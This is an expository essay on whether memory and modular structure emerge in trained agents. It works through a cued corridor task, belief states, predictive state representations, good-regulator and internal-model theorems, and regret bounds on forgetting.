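# Modularity and memory as emergent structure in goal-directed learning systems

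## The question, and what "not built in" means

A learning system can acquire an internal organisation that nobody designed. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training changes the strengths of the connections, called weights. Engineers usually specify what counts as success and leave the rest to training. Researchers have looked in such networks for memory, a record of past observations that affects later actions, and for modules, parts that do different jobs. Biologists look for both in brains and bodies, where no engineer specified anything. The question in both fields is whether doing well at goals makes such structure unavoidable, only useful, or neither.

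An agent is a system that acts over time, alternating between receiving an observation and taking an action until the episode ends. Its policy is the rule that turns whatever information it has available into an action, and the rule may involve chance (turn left with probability 0.7, say). Training changes the policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, a reward signal scores the results, often only at the end of the episode, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. In imitation learning, the algorithm trains the agent to copy an expert's actions. Evolution, natural or simulated, works on a population. Variants that do better leave more copies, and random mutations make the copies differ from their parents. In their plain form, all of these processes reward only behaviour, and the internal structure that produces it is a by-product.

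### The corridor task

An agent starts at one end of a corridor. On its first step, it sees a light on the left or the right. The light correctly indicates which side a reward is on in 90% of episodes. The agent then walks forward past a series of identical views to a junction, which also looks the same every time, and must turn left or right. The reward is on each side equally often.

The agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. At the junction, two episodes can have different cues in their histories but the same current observation. The environment is therefore partially observable, meaning that the current observation does not reveal everything relevant about the state of the world.

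An agent that turns the way the light pointed succeeds in 90% of episodes. No policy can do better, because nothing else in the history helps predict where the reward is. A policy that acts only on the current view turns left at the junction with some probability *q*. The junction always looks the same, so *q* cannot depend on the cue, and the policy's chance of success is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½ for any *q*.

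Regret measures such a shortfall as a fraction of the best achievable score, so the memoryless agent's regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. An agent that retains the cue in four episodes out of five and guesses in the fifth succeeds 82% of the time, for a regret of about 0.09. The regret from lacking memory depends on the margin, the distance of the relevant probability from one half, which is 0.4 here. If the light were right only 51% of the time, the margin would be 0.01, the memoryless agent's regret would be about 0.02, and training would do little to favour memory.

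The task adapts the T-maze, a standard memory test in reinforcement learning that goes back to *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001). *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a version in which the first square always reveals the correct side, the hallway has a length of ten, and the agent gets +4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. In the adapted task, the cue is right only 90% of the time, so even the best agent sometimes fails.

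Small details of such tasks can let an agent succeed without memory. In preliminary experiments for *Explain My Surprise* (2022), a three-dimensional game was meant to require remembering the colour of a column, but a memoryless agent learned to keep the column in sight at all times, even in a room full of walls. An agent might also mark a left cue by standing on the left side of a room. To prevent this, the T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) holds the player in a separate room after the cue and then transports it to the centre of the maze. In the corridor task, the agent can only walk forward and cannot look back, which prevents both tricks.

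### Four degrees of "built in"

A designer always supplies something, so "not built in" needs a statement of what the designer did supply.

A learning system has at least some trainable capacity built in. A recurrent network has the capacity for memory because it feeds its internal state back to itself at every step, so its state at the junction can depend on the light shown at the start. But before training, its weights are typically random, and nothing in them favours retaining the cue over the colour of the walls. If the trained network's state reliably separates left-cue histories from right-cue histories, and its turns depend on the difference, then the network learned to use that distinction during training.

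An architecture may also come with a store or a partition already in place. Bakker's agent used long short-term memory, a recurrent design with dedicated cells that can hold a value over many steps. A transformer goes further and gives the policy access to a stretch of past inputs. For modules, the equivalent is a network that its designer has split into subnetworks in advance. Nobody should be surprised to find a store or a split in such a system, although what ends up in the store, or which subnetwork takes on which job, can still be a finding. (Simulated evolution needs the same scrutiny. If the permitted mutations only add or delete whole blocks of units, the blocks are built in.)

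The training objective can reward the structure directly. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to imitate an expert in a task where two early cues determine how to grasp an object and, later, where to place it, with waits in between. In the hardest version, with camera images and the longest wait, none of eight training runs produced an adequate memory. When they added a term to the objective that rewarded the network for predicting the expert's future behaviour, six of eight runs produced one, and the rate of task success rose from 0.08 to 0.57. The added term contributed to the memory in those six runs. It could also leave information in memory that the task did not need, so such a memory may not be a reliable record of what the task requires. A penalty on connections is less direct, since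 it rewards sparse wiring, which may or may not lead to modules.

Finally, the designer can set the content. If a programmer creates a variable called "cue side" and a rule for reading it at the junction, the network has nothing left to learn. Using an objective that requires the network to identify a hidden quantity comes close to doing the same. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, the object had one of up to 512 hidden masses, but the mass did not affect the expert's choice of action. Networks that learned only to imitate the expert carried at most 0.10 bit in memory during the grasp (one bit separates two equally likely possibilities). Adding a requirement to identify the mass raised this to between 2.25 and 8.71 bits, depending on the setting, although good performance did not require the extra information.

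A report that a recurrent network "learned to remember" is a claim about what the network learned to store. The architecture supplied the capacity to store information, but the content came from training.

### From good regulators to selection theorems

The idea that success requires internal structure predates modern machine learning. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to change the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory" for engineers and to give neuroscience a theoretical basis. In their setup, a system has a state *S*, a regulator makes a response *R*, and together these determine an outcome *Z*. Regulation succeeds when the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, is as low as possible.

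Their proof starts with a regulator that, in the same state of the system, sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, *z*₂. Shifting probability towards whichever of the two is already more common overall makes the outcomes less spread out, so this regulator cannot have been optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each state. It may still choose at random between responses that lead to that outcome, but this doesn't improve the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator doesn't choose at random, so its response is a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system.

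The result is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby allowed that some optimal regulators are not models, and set these aside as unnecessarily complex. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the fixed function may be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing in every state counts as a model of the system. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, because a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F meets it.

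More importantly for memory, the proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, as Wentworth (2021) observed in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. In the corridor, this would be an agent that can see the reward from the junction. It could follow the rule "reward on the left, turn left", which satisfies the theorem and requires no memory. Even with this assumption relaxed, Wentworth argued, the proof shows only that a simple optimal regulator behaves as if it first works out the state and then acts on it. The regulator may not do this internally.

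Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, start from a different problem, which is that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model in them. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates on sensory input. But the interpretation is partly the observer's choice, and the beliefs may be trivial. This preserves the old slogan that a good regulator must be a model of its system, but removes most of its predictive content, at least for anyone who hopes to find a model by inspecting a network.

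Control theorists reached a firmer conclusion for a narrower class of systems. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, showed that a linear regulator which keeps working under small changes in the system's parameters must use feedback and contain a model of the process that generates the signals it tracks or cancels. Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, extended the idea to abstract automata, where the reasoning is easiest to follow. A feedback controller responds to error, the gap between the target and the actual output. While tracking is perfect, the error is zero, so nothing outside the controller is driving it. If the target keeps moving, the output must still move with it, so the controller's own dynamics must reproduce the target's.

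The most familiar case is the integrator in an ordinary industrial controller, which follows a target that jumps to a new constant value. It accumulates past error and holds its output steady once the error is gone, which is a primitive form of memory. The abstract version of the principle makes strong assumptions. It requires perfect regulation and a controller that is autonomous whenever the system is on target. *The Internal Model Principle*, a plain-language explainer, shows that it also treats the controller and environment together as one deterministic system. An unreliable cue makes perfect regulation impossible, so the principle does not cover the corridor task.

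Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem comes closer, because its regulator receives some information before it has to act. The regulator keeps a summary of this early information, and later information determines which decision problem it faces. Suppose that the regulator decides optimally and that its summary holds no more information than optimal decisions require. Suppose also that the possible problems are varied enough that whenever two pieces of early information support different probabilities for the state of the world, at least one problem calls for different choices. Then the summary must correspond exactly to those probabilities, which make up the belief state.

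Suppose the corridor light is right 90% of the time in some episodes and 60% in others, and its colour shows which. If the junction offers only a left and a right turn, the agent needs to remember which side the light indicated but can forget the colour. Now suppose the junction sometimes also offers a guaranteed prize worth 70% of the reward. The agent should then follow the light if it is 90% reliable and take the prize if it is 60% reliable, so it must remember the colour too. The first view is the same in both versions, but the wider variety of later choices makes more of it worth remembering.

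Later that year, Wentworth (2021) named this family of results in *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem describes the internal structure that tends to appear in agents that some process selects for performance across a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, machine-learning training or profitability in a market. Many selection theorems leave out the process and describe only what the best policies have in common, so a separate argument must show that the process finds such policies. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved theorems of this type about memory for agents with low average regret, which need not be optimal.

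### Sufficient, necessary and learned

"Good agents have memory" can mean that memory is enough for good action, that good action is impossible without it, or that training will produce it. These claims need different kinds of support, and much confusion comes from treating an argument for one as an argument for another.

We can show that a structure is sufficient by building one agent that has it and does well. In the corridor, an agent can succeed by storing a single bit for the side of the light, by recording the whole episode, or by keeping a running estimate of the probability that the reward is on the left. A general sufficiency result from the classical theory of decisions under partial observability is that an agent can act optimally using only its belief state, but this does not imply that every optimal agent has a belief state.

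A claim of necessity has to cover every possible policy. The calculation with *q* above does this for a small case, showing that any agent that succeeds more than half the time must let the cue influence its turn at the junction by some route. The conclusion depends on the task, since the agent would not need to remember the light if it were shown again at the junction. It also requires only that the agent distinguish a left cue from a right cue, and doesn't specify how the agent stores that distinction. The agent could use one unit, a pattern across several hundred, or two redundant copies in different parts of the network, and it would score 90% in each case. A preference for one arrangement over another has to come from another factor, such as a penalty on connections, noise in the units, or goals that change over time.

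Whether training finds the structure depends on the learning process. Wonham's elementary restatement of the principle, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), left learning and adaptation as open problems. They are hard in practice because, to learn to keep the cue, an algorithm has to connect success at the junction with how the network handled an observation many steps earlier. Li and colleagues tested this on the memory chain, a benchmark in which the agent sees a few bits, waits, and must then report one of them. The task requires the same memory however long the wait, but learning became less reliable as the delay grew. Of 192 training runs, 87 produced an adequate memory, but none of the 32 runs with two or three bits and a delay of 100 steps did.

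Those networks had room for the bits and could not have succeeded without them. A proof of necessity therefore lets us infer structure from success. If a network does well in the corridor, it must store the cue somewhere. The proof does not show whether a given network will do well.

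## What counts as memory

An agent in the corridor could carry the cue to the junction inside its network or even in its choice of which wall to walk along. A definition of memory should not depend on the form of the record. Nayebi gives one that depends only on what the record does. Let *h* be the history up to and including the current observation, and let *M* be some function of it. A policy π acts through *M* if the history affects its choice of action *a* only by way of *M*(*h*):

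π(*a* | *h*) = π(*a* | *M*(*h*))

When *M* has the same value for two histories, the agent aliases them and must act the same way after both. The agent has memory if *M* takes different values for histories that end in the same observation and the difference affects what the agent does.

Every policy satisfies the equation if *M* returns the whole history, so the equation alone does not show what an agent remembers. The informative choice is the coarsest *M* that satisfies the equation, which merges any two histories after which the agent would behave identically from then on. An agent halfway down the corridor steps forward whichever cue it saw, but a later action will depend on the cue, so *M* has to keep the two histories apart until then. Keeping them apart takes one bit for an agent that turns the way the light pointed.

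The definition excludes records that the agent never uses. Suppose an experimenter can decode the cue from a network's activity at the junction, but the network always turns left. The network holds a trace of the cue, but under this definition it has no memory of it.

### Belief states

The belief state is the probability of each possible hidden state of the world, given the history. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the rule for keeping it up to date. Let *b*(*s*) be the current probability of hidden state *s*. The agent takes action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), and the agent receives observation *o* with probability *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*). The new belief is

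*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the effects of the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the corridor, the hidden state is the side of the reward. It never changes, so only the reliability of the light matters. The belief that the reward is on the left starts at 0.5, and a left cue raises it to

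0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The identical views on the way to the junction are equally likely whichever side the reward is on, so the belief stays at 0.9.

A second light is also right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first light's. If both point left, the belief in "left" becomes 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. If they conflict, it returns to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. Each light pointing left multiplies the odds on "left" by nine, and each light pointing right divides them by nine. The agent therefore needs to remember only the number of lights pointing left minus the number pointing right, however many such lights there are. It can forget their order, and after two conflicting lights it has the same belief as an agent that saw none. This assumes the agent's model is correct. If the second light merely copied the first, their agreement would add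 no information and the belief should stay at 0.9.

The belief state is all the agent needs to act optimally, because it determines the probability of everything that can happen next under any plan. If two histories lead to the same belief, any plan has the same expected future reward after either one. Updating the belief requires only the old belief, the last action and the new observation, so the agent can discard the history as it goes. Kaelbling and colleagues use this to turn the original problem into a fully observed one whose states are beliefs and whose reward for taking action *a* is the expected reward Σₛ *b*(*s*)*R*(*s*, *a*). This reward is accurate as long as the agent's beliefs come from a correct model, because they then match how often each state really occurs. The agent therefore doesn't earn reward just for believing that it is in a good state, though Kaelbling and colleagues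 note that it can seem to.

The result comes from operations research. Nayebi traces it to Sondik's 1971 work. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) studied the same problem of controlling a process whose states the controller cannot observe directly, in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*.

An optimal agent may remember less than its belief state. With two lights and a choice of only left or right, an agent that keeps the full belief wins whenever both lights are right (81% of episodes) and half the time when they conflict (18%), for a total of 90%. An agent that ignores the second light also wins 90%. The second light becomes useful once the agent can also choose a guaranteed prize worth 70% of the reward. The full-belief agent takes the prize when the lights conflict and averages 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.7 = 0.936, while the agent that ignores the second light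 still averages 0.90.

Even then, the agent doesn't need the exact probability at the moment of choice. It should turn left if its belief in "left" is above 0.7, turn right if it is below 0.3, and take the prize if it is in between. Kaelbling and colleagues show that this holds generally over a fixed number of steps. The value of any one plan is a linear function of the belief, so the space of beliefs divides into regions, each with its own best plan. Storing only the most probable state would erase the middle region. In their example, a lost robot may do best to stop and read a map, but a robot that knows where it is would waste time by doing so.

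### Predictive states

Belief states refer to hidden states, which the agent never observes. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002) proposed summarising the history by predictions about observable events instead. These predictions are about tests. A test is a sequence of actions paired with observations, such as "turn left, see the reward", and its probability is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state lists the probabilities of a set of tests, chosen so that these probabilities determine that of every other test. At the junction, if the agent can see the reward when it finds it, the single test "turn left, see the reward" is enough. After one left cue, its probability is 0.9.

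Littman and colleagues proved that if some model with *n* hidden states describes the environment, then *n* or fewer tests are enough to predict every other test. Each test has a list of *n* numbers, which are its probabilities starting from each hidden state. At most *n* such lists can be linearly independent, so we can choose *n* or fewer tests such that every other test's list is a weighted sum of theirs. A test's probability given the history is the average of its list, weighted by the belief state, so it is the same weighted sum of the chosen tests' probabilities.

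They considered only prediction, not rewards. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) examines the gap this leaves for control. Suppose the corridor episode ends as soon as the agent turns, and the agent never sees whether it found the reward. No future observation then depends on which side the reward is on, so every test has the same probability after a left cue as after a right cue. The predictive state therefore does not distinguish the two cues, although the best turn depends on which one the agent saw.

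Baisero and Amato's example is a corridor of five cells in which the agent picks up a load at one end and drops it at the other. The agent can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. The task has ten hidden states (five positions, loaded or not). Five tests are enough to predict all observations, because the load never affects what the agent sees. But the load does affect the reward, and an agent in the middle of the corridor needs to know whether it is carrying a load to choose a direction.

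A predictive state therefore suffices for optimal action when it also determines the expected reward of each action. Baisero and Amato show that, in the linear case, it does so exactly when the rewards for each action, listed by hidden state, are a weighted sum of the chosen tests' probabilities, listed the same way. Several standard benchmark problems don't meet this condition. Treating the reward as another observation would restore the missing information, but the agent could then use rewards to infer the hidden state while acting, which the original task may not allow. Baisero and Amato instead include reward predictions in the predictive state without showing the agent the rewards.

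### Knowledge in the weights

The weights of a trained corridor agent contain information as well. They encode that the light is worth following, for instance. In ordinary speech this is also a kind of memory, and Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, describe what such agents learn as procedural or habit memory. But it is the same in every episode, so it is not a function of the current history. If the reward were on the left in 80% of episodes and there were no light, an agent that always turned left would have learned something true about its environment and would remember nothing. (If the weights go on changing while the agent acts, they do depend on the history, and to that extent they count as memory.)

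Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much knowledge a policy can carry without memory. Their environment has *n* states, which the agent observes fully, and *m* actions. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state assigns one action to each state, so there are *mⁿ* such policies. They calculated how much an observer learns about the environment from being told which policy is optimal. The observer knows the agent's goal but not how the environment works, and so starts with a uniform prior over its transition probabilities.

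Learning the optimal policy gives exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, for any reward that depends on the state and is not the same in every state. Swapping the effects of the actions on which two policies differ turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where the other is. Because this swap preserves volume in the space of environments and ties have probability zero, each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore cuts the possibilities by a factor of *mⁿ*.

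With ten states and four actions, that comes to 20 bits. The policy depends only on the current state, so all 20 bits are knowledge and none is memory. Harwood and colleagues list the absence of memory as a limitation of their result, but it also lets the result separate knowledge from memory cleanly. The 20 bits are what an observer could infer from the policy, which doesn't imply that the agent contains a map of its environment in any recognisable form. They are also a small part of what there is to know, since an environment of this size has 360 independent transition probabilities.

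### Records in the body and the environment

Suppose the corridor is wide enough for the agent to choose a side. The agent moves to the wall on the cued side, then stays beside whichever wall is next to it and turns to that side at the junction. It succeeds in 90% of episodes, yet each action depends only on the current view, which includes the wall. Its policy is therefore memoryless by the definition above. The earlier proof that memoryless agents succeed only half the time does not apply, because it relies on the junction always looking the same.

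The cue still influences the turn, but through the agent's position. We can reasonably call this external memory, as long as we don't take it as evidence about the inside of the network. An experimenter can locate the record by pushing the agent to the opposite wall halfway along. If the agent then turns towards its new wall, the record was in its position. If it still turns the way the light pointed, it has an internal record. What counts as external also depends on where the agent's boundary lies. The angle of a robot's arm is an observation for the robot's control software, but part of the internal state of the robot as a whole.

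Organisms leave records in their surroundings too. Martin and colleagues cite an argument that slime mould trails serve as external memory, and offer a formal account of the idea, defining an artifact as an observation that can occur only if another particular observation occurred earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page before putting a book down, so finding a folded page guarantees that she had the book open earlier.

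Their theorem states that a history containing an artifact can lose one observation without losing any information about the next observation. Let *H* be the full history and *H*′ the history without the earlier observation *X* that the artifact guarantees. The information in *H* about the next observation equals the information in *H*′ about it plus whatever *X* adds once *H*′ is known. *X* adds nothing, because the artifact is still in *H*′ and determines *X*. The proof requires the artifact to show both that *X* happened and when, but a folded page does not show when. The theorem describes what a record must contain and does not establish whether a learning agent will use the saving.

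To test that, Martin and colleagues trained agents to find a hidden goal on a 13 × 13 grid. The agents acted only on the current image, which showed the nearby cells as faint patterns of noise. In some versions, the image also showed a path to the goal, a set of geometric landmarks, or a fading trail that the agent left as it moved. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs for the simplest agents, which computed the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels.

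| Weights per action | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Agent's own trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

Agents with 16 weights that could see the shortest path did better than agents with 64 weights that could not. Martin and colleagues say an agent externalises memory whenever a smaller agent with an artifact beats a larger one without it. However, they measure capacity by the number of learned weights, which hold fixed knowledge. The path and the landmarks were also there from the start, and recorded nothing that the agent had seen or done. They worked as signposts, and the results show that signposts reduce how much an agent has to learn. The smaller agents also saw less, because each weight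 corresponded to a pixel, so an agent with 16 weights saw only a 4 × 4 patch.

The agent's own trail is the real test of external memory, and the evidence there is weaker. The experiment met its criterion because agents with 256 weights and the trail did better than agents with 400 weights and no trail. But even without the trail, agents with 256 weights did slightly better than those with 400. At 256 weights, the trail raised the average from 6,842 to 7,599, a gap of about one and a half standard errors. The experiment makes it plausible, but does not firmly establish, that agents come to use their own trails without being told to.

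### Memoryless policies that randomise

Randomness can partly make up for an agent's lack of memory. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares in which the third from the left is the goal and the other three look the same. The agent can move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If a move would take the agent off the end of the row, it stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the three non-goal squares.

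With these numbers, an agent that always goes east needs about 4.5 steps on average to reach the goal. If it starts at the eastern end, it has to wait for a move to go wrong. An agent that goes east with probability ¾ at every step needs about 2.9 steps. Its behaviour varies, but its probabilities are the same after every history, so it has no memory. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, randomness lets an agent sometimes act differently in places that look alike and keeps it from getting stuck in a loop.

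An agent that repeats the cycle east, east, west does better still, at about 2.3 steps. It has memory, since it must keep track of where it is in the cycle. The cycle works because, after two moves east without reaching the goal, the belief state's probability that the agent is at the eastern end has risen from 0.33 to 0.74, so it should turn back. Here the agent needs to remember its own actions, which are as much a part of the history as its observations. In the corridor task, by contrast, randomising gains nothing.

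### Transformers that receive the whole history

A transformer can receive every past observation as input at every step. If "the current observation" meant everything the network receives, no such system would have memory. The definition therefore has to refer to what the environment shows the agent now, and earlier views count as history even when the network receives them again. One can test whether a transformer remembers the cue by changing only the cue in its input and seeing whether it turns the other way. A transformer that ignores the cue aliases left and right, even though the cue is in its input.

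A recurrent network has to retain the cue throughout the walk because it cannot access earlier inputs, whereas a transformer need not use the cue until the junction, when it can retrieve it from its context. A researcher who examined the transformer's activity halfway down the corridor might find no running summary of the episode, but this would not show that the agent lacked memory.

Most transformers can take in only a limited stretch of the past, and for some tasks no fixed length is enough. Littman and colleagues give an example with five states in a row. One action, "float", moves the system one step left or right at random. The other, "reset", sends it to the right-hand end and produces a signal only if the system was already there. The chance of a signal is 1 if there have been no floats since the last reset, 0.5 after one or two and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling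 towards 0.2. If the last reset lies outside the window, the agent cannot work out the exact probability, whereas a predictive state with two tests can keep track of it indefinitely. A long window still gives a close estimate here, because the probability soon settles near 0.2. The loss is larger in the corridor, where the cue drops out of the input once the walk is longer than the window, and the agent's success rate falls from 90% to 50%.

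## Whether hidden information makes memory necessary

The corridor calculation proves that one small task requires memory. A general result would have to identify which tasks require it, what an agent must remember, and how much the agent loses by forgetting. Wentworth's repaired version of the good regulator theorem, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, covers what an agent must remember when it receives information before it knows what it will need the information for.

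### Storing information before the task is known

Wentworth's regulator keeps a summary of its early data, and later data determines which decision problem, or "game", it faces. A two-part proof shows that this summary must match the regulator's beliefs.

Suppose two pieces of early data support different beliefs about the state of the world. By assumption, the games are varied enough that at least one has different best choices under the two beliefs. A regulator that stored the same summary in both cases would act the same way in that game, so it would fail to make the best choice in at least one case. An optimal regulator must therefore store different summaries.

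If two pieces of early data support the same belief, the regulator faces the same problem in each game whichever one it saw. If each problem also has a single best strategy, the regulator acts identically in both cases, so recording which data it saw would never change a decision. Wentworth assumes that the regulator stores as little information as it can, so it stores the same summary for both. The summaries therefore match the beliefs one to one.

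Only the first half of this argument depends on performance. Good performance requires the regulator to keep a minimum amount of information, but a regulator that recorded everything would also be optimal unless we assume a penalty for storage.

The theorem also applies only to exactly optimal agents, which is a serious limit. In the corridor example, the coloured lights are right 90% or 60% of the time, depending on their colour. Suppose the colours are equally common and the guaranteed prize, worth 70% of the reward, appears in 1% of episodes. In those episodes, an agent that remembers the colour averages 0.80 and one that forgets it averages 0.75. Over all episodes, the averages are 0.7505 and 0.7500. The forgetful agent has a regret below a tenth of one per cent, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't optimal. To be useful for trained systems, a theorem has to allow for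 imperfect agents and bound how much an agent with a given regret can forget.

### Goals about the state of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that covers imperfect agents, but only in environments the agent observes fully. The agent receives goals with several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. They assume that, for every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible. They show that the agent's choices reveal the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

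The method is to give the agent either-or goals. Suppose it has to try an action 100 times in some state, and its first move commits it to predicting either that at most *k* of the tries will lead to a particular next state or that more than *k* will. It succeeds if the prediction is right. A competent agent chooses the likelier prediction, so if it switches at around *k* = 30, the transition probability must be near 0.3. Longer goals give more precise estimates. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not know any transition probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues found that their method still worked on agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the average regret was low.

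The method recovers a fixed fact about the environment, so this is knowledge in the agent's weights rather than memory. Richens and colleagues named partial observability as a limitation of their proof, saying it was unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that randomise and see only part of the state. The result requires an agent to fall short of the best possible performance by less than half, because an agent that chose its first move by a coin flip would never fall short by more than half. An agent within 10% of the best on goals with 100 tries lets us estimate a transition probability of one half to within 0.08. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also showed that the proof needs only goals with two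 alternatives, rather than goals that combine a huge number.

In the extension to partial observability, the goals still refer to the hidden states, so a try counts even if the agent can't tell that it is in the right state. After the opening move, the agent can do no better than move at random, because there is no time limit and a random walk will eventually make all the tries. The theorem therefore holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent has no observations worth remembering and only has to keep track of whether it has made its opening move. To choose that move well, it needs to know the transition probabilities, but this knowledge is again in the weights.

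Cifuentes notes that an agent can achieve one of these goals without realising it, and that a penalty for delay could make the theorem false. If the goals referred to observations instead of states, an agent to which all states looked the same could be optimal without knowing how they were connected. Cifuentes leaves open what an agent would have to know to pursue goals about observations optimally.

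### Bets on future observations

Nayebi uses goals that are bets about observations. Each bet concerns a test in the sense used for predictive states, such as "turn left, see the reward". The agent reports "yes" or "no", the test's actions then take place either way, and the agent wins if its report was correct.

Let *p* be the probability, given the history, that the test succeeds. The margin is *m* = |*p* − ½|, so the better of the two bets wins with probability ½ + *m* and the worse one with probability ½ − *m*. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability *w*, its chance of winning is

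*V* = (1 − *w*)(½ + *m*) + *w*(½ − *m*) = ½ + *m* − 2*mw*

The best achievable chance is ½ + *m*, so the regret is

1 − *V* / (½ + *m*) = 2*mw* / (½ + *m*) = *w* · 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

An agent that always makes the wrong bet has regret *c*(*m*) = 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*). This regret rises from 0, when the test is a coin flip, to 1, when the outcome is certain.

Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about clear cases. Suppose its average regret is 0.05 and half of its bets have a margin of at least 0.4, for which *c* is 0.889. Its average probability of choosing wrongly on those bets is then at most 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.889), or about 0.11. Nayebi also has to assume that "yes" and "no" are each the clear favourite some of the time. Otherwise an agent that always said "yes" could do well, just as a constant regulator could satisfy Conant and Ashby's theorem.

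This alone does not require memory, because the current observation might reveal the answer. To isolate memory, Nayebi compares two histories that end in the same observation. Suppose the agent aliases them, so that it says "yes" with the same probability *q* after both, and that the test succeeds with probability at least ½ + γ after the first history and at most ½ − γ after the second. The agent then bets wrongly with probability 1 − *q* after the first and *q* after the second. These probabilities add up to 1 for any *q*, so their average is ½ even if the agent randomises, and the average regret is at least *c*(γ)/2.

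To cover a whole evaluation, draw a pair of histories with the same current observation, and a test, at random. Let *A* be the probability that the agent aliases the pair and that the test calls for opposite bets with margins of at least γ. Then

average regret ≥ *A* · *c*(γ) / 2

In the corridor, turning left amounts to betting "yes" on the test "turn left, see the reward". This test succeeds with probability 0.9 after a left cue and 0.1 after a right cue, so the margin is 0.4 and *c* is 1.6/1.8, or 0.889. A memoryless agent aliases every pair of left and right cues, so *A* is 1 and its regret is at least 0.444. Its actual regret is also 0.444, so the bound is exact here. The next table shows how the regret from forgetting depends on the light.

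| How often the light is right | Margin | Regret if always wrong, *c* | Least regret without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.889 | 0.444 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.990 | 0.495 |

The inequality also limits how much an agent with a given regret can have forgotten. If its average regret is *r*, then *A* is at most 2*r*/*c*(γ). An agent with a regret of 0.05 in the 90% corridor can alias at most about 11% of the pairs of left-cue and right-cue histories. We can calculate this bound from the agent's score without looking inside the network.

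### From yes-or-no bets to probabilities

The theorem requires an agent to distinguish two histories only if the chance that a "yes" bet wins is above one half after one history and below one half after the other. If the cues are coloured lights, for example, that chance might be 0.9 after a left cue of one colour and 0.6 after a left cue of another. "Yes" is the right bet in both cases, so the agent can forget the colour.

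Nayebi proves that no collection of yes-or-no bets fixes this in general. In his example, the agent first sees an uninformative observation. After that it sees only zeros, with probability *r*, or only ones, with probability 1 − *r*, and its actions have no effect. Let *r* be 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another. Every test in these environments has probability 0, 1 − *r*, *r* or 1. Because *r* is above one half in both, the right bet in either environment is "yes" exactly when a run of zeros would count as success. Even if an agent made every possible bet correctly, its bets would not show which environment it was in, although the predictive states differ.

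The solution is to vary the alternative to the test. In a threshold bet, the agent chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance λ of winning. It should choose the test if *p* is greater than λ. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal agent prefers the test to nine of them if *p* is 0.9 and to six of them if *p* is 0.6, so the fraction of lotteries it turns down estimates *p*.

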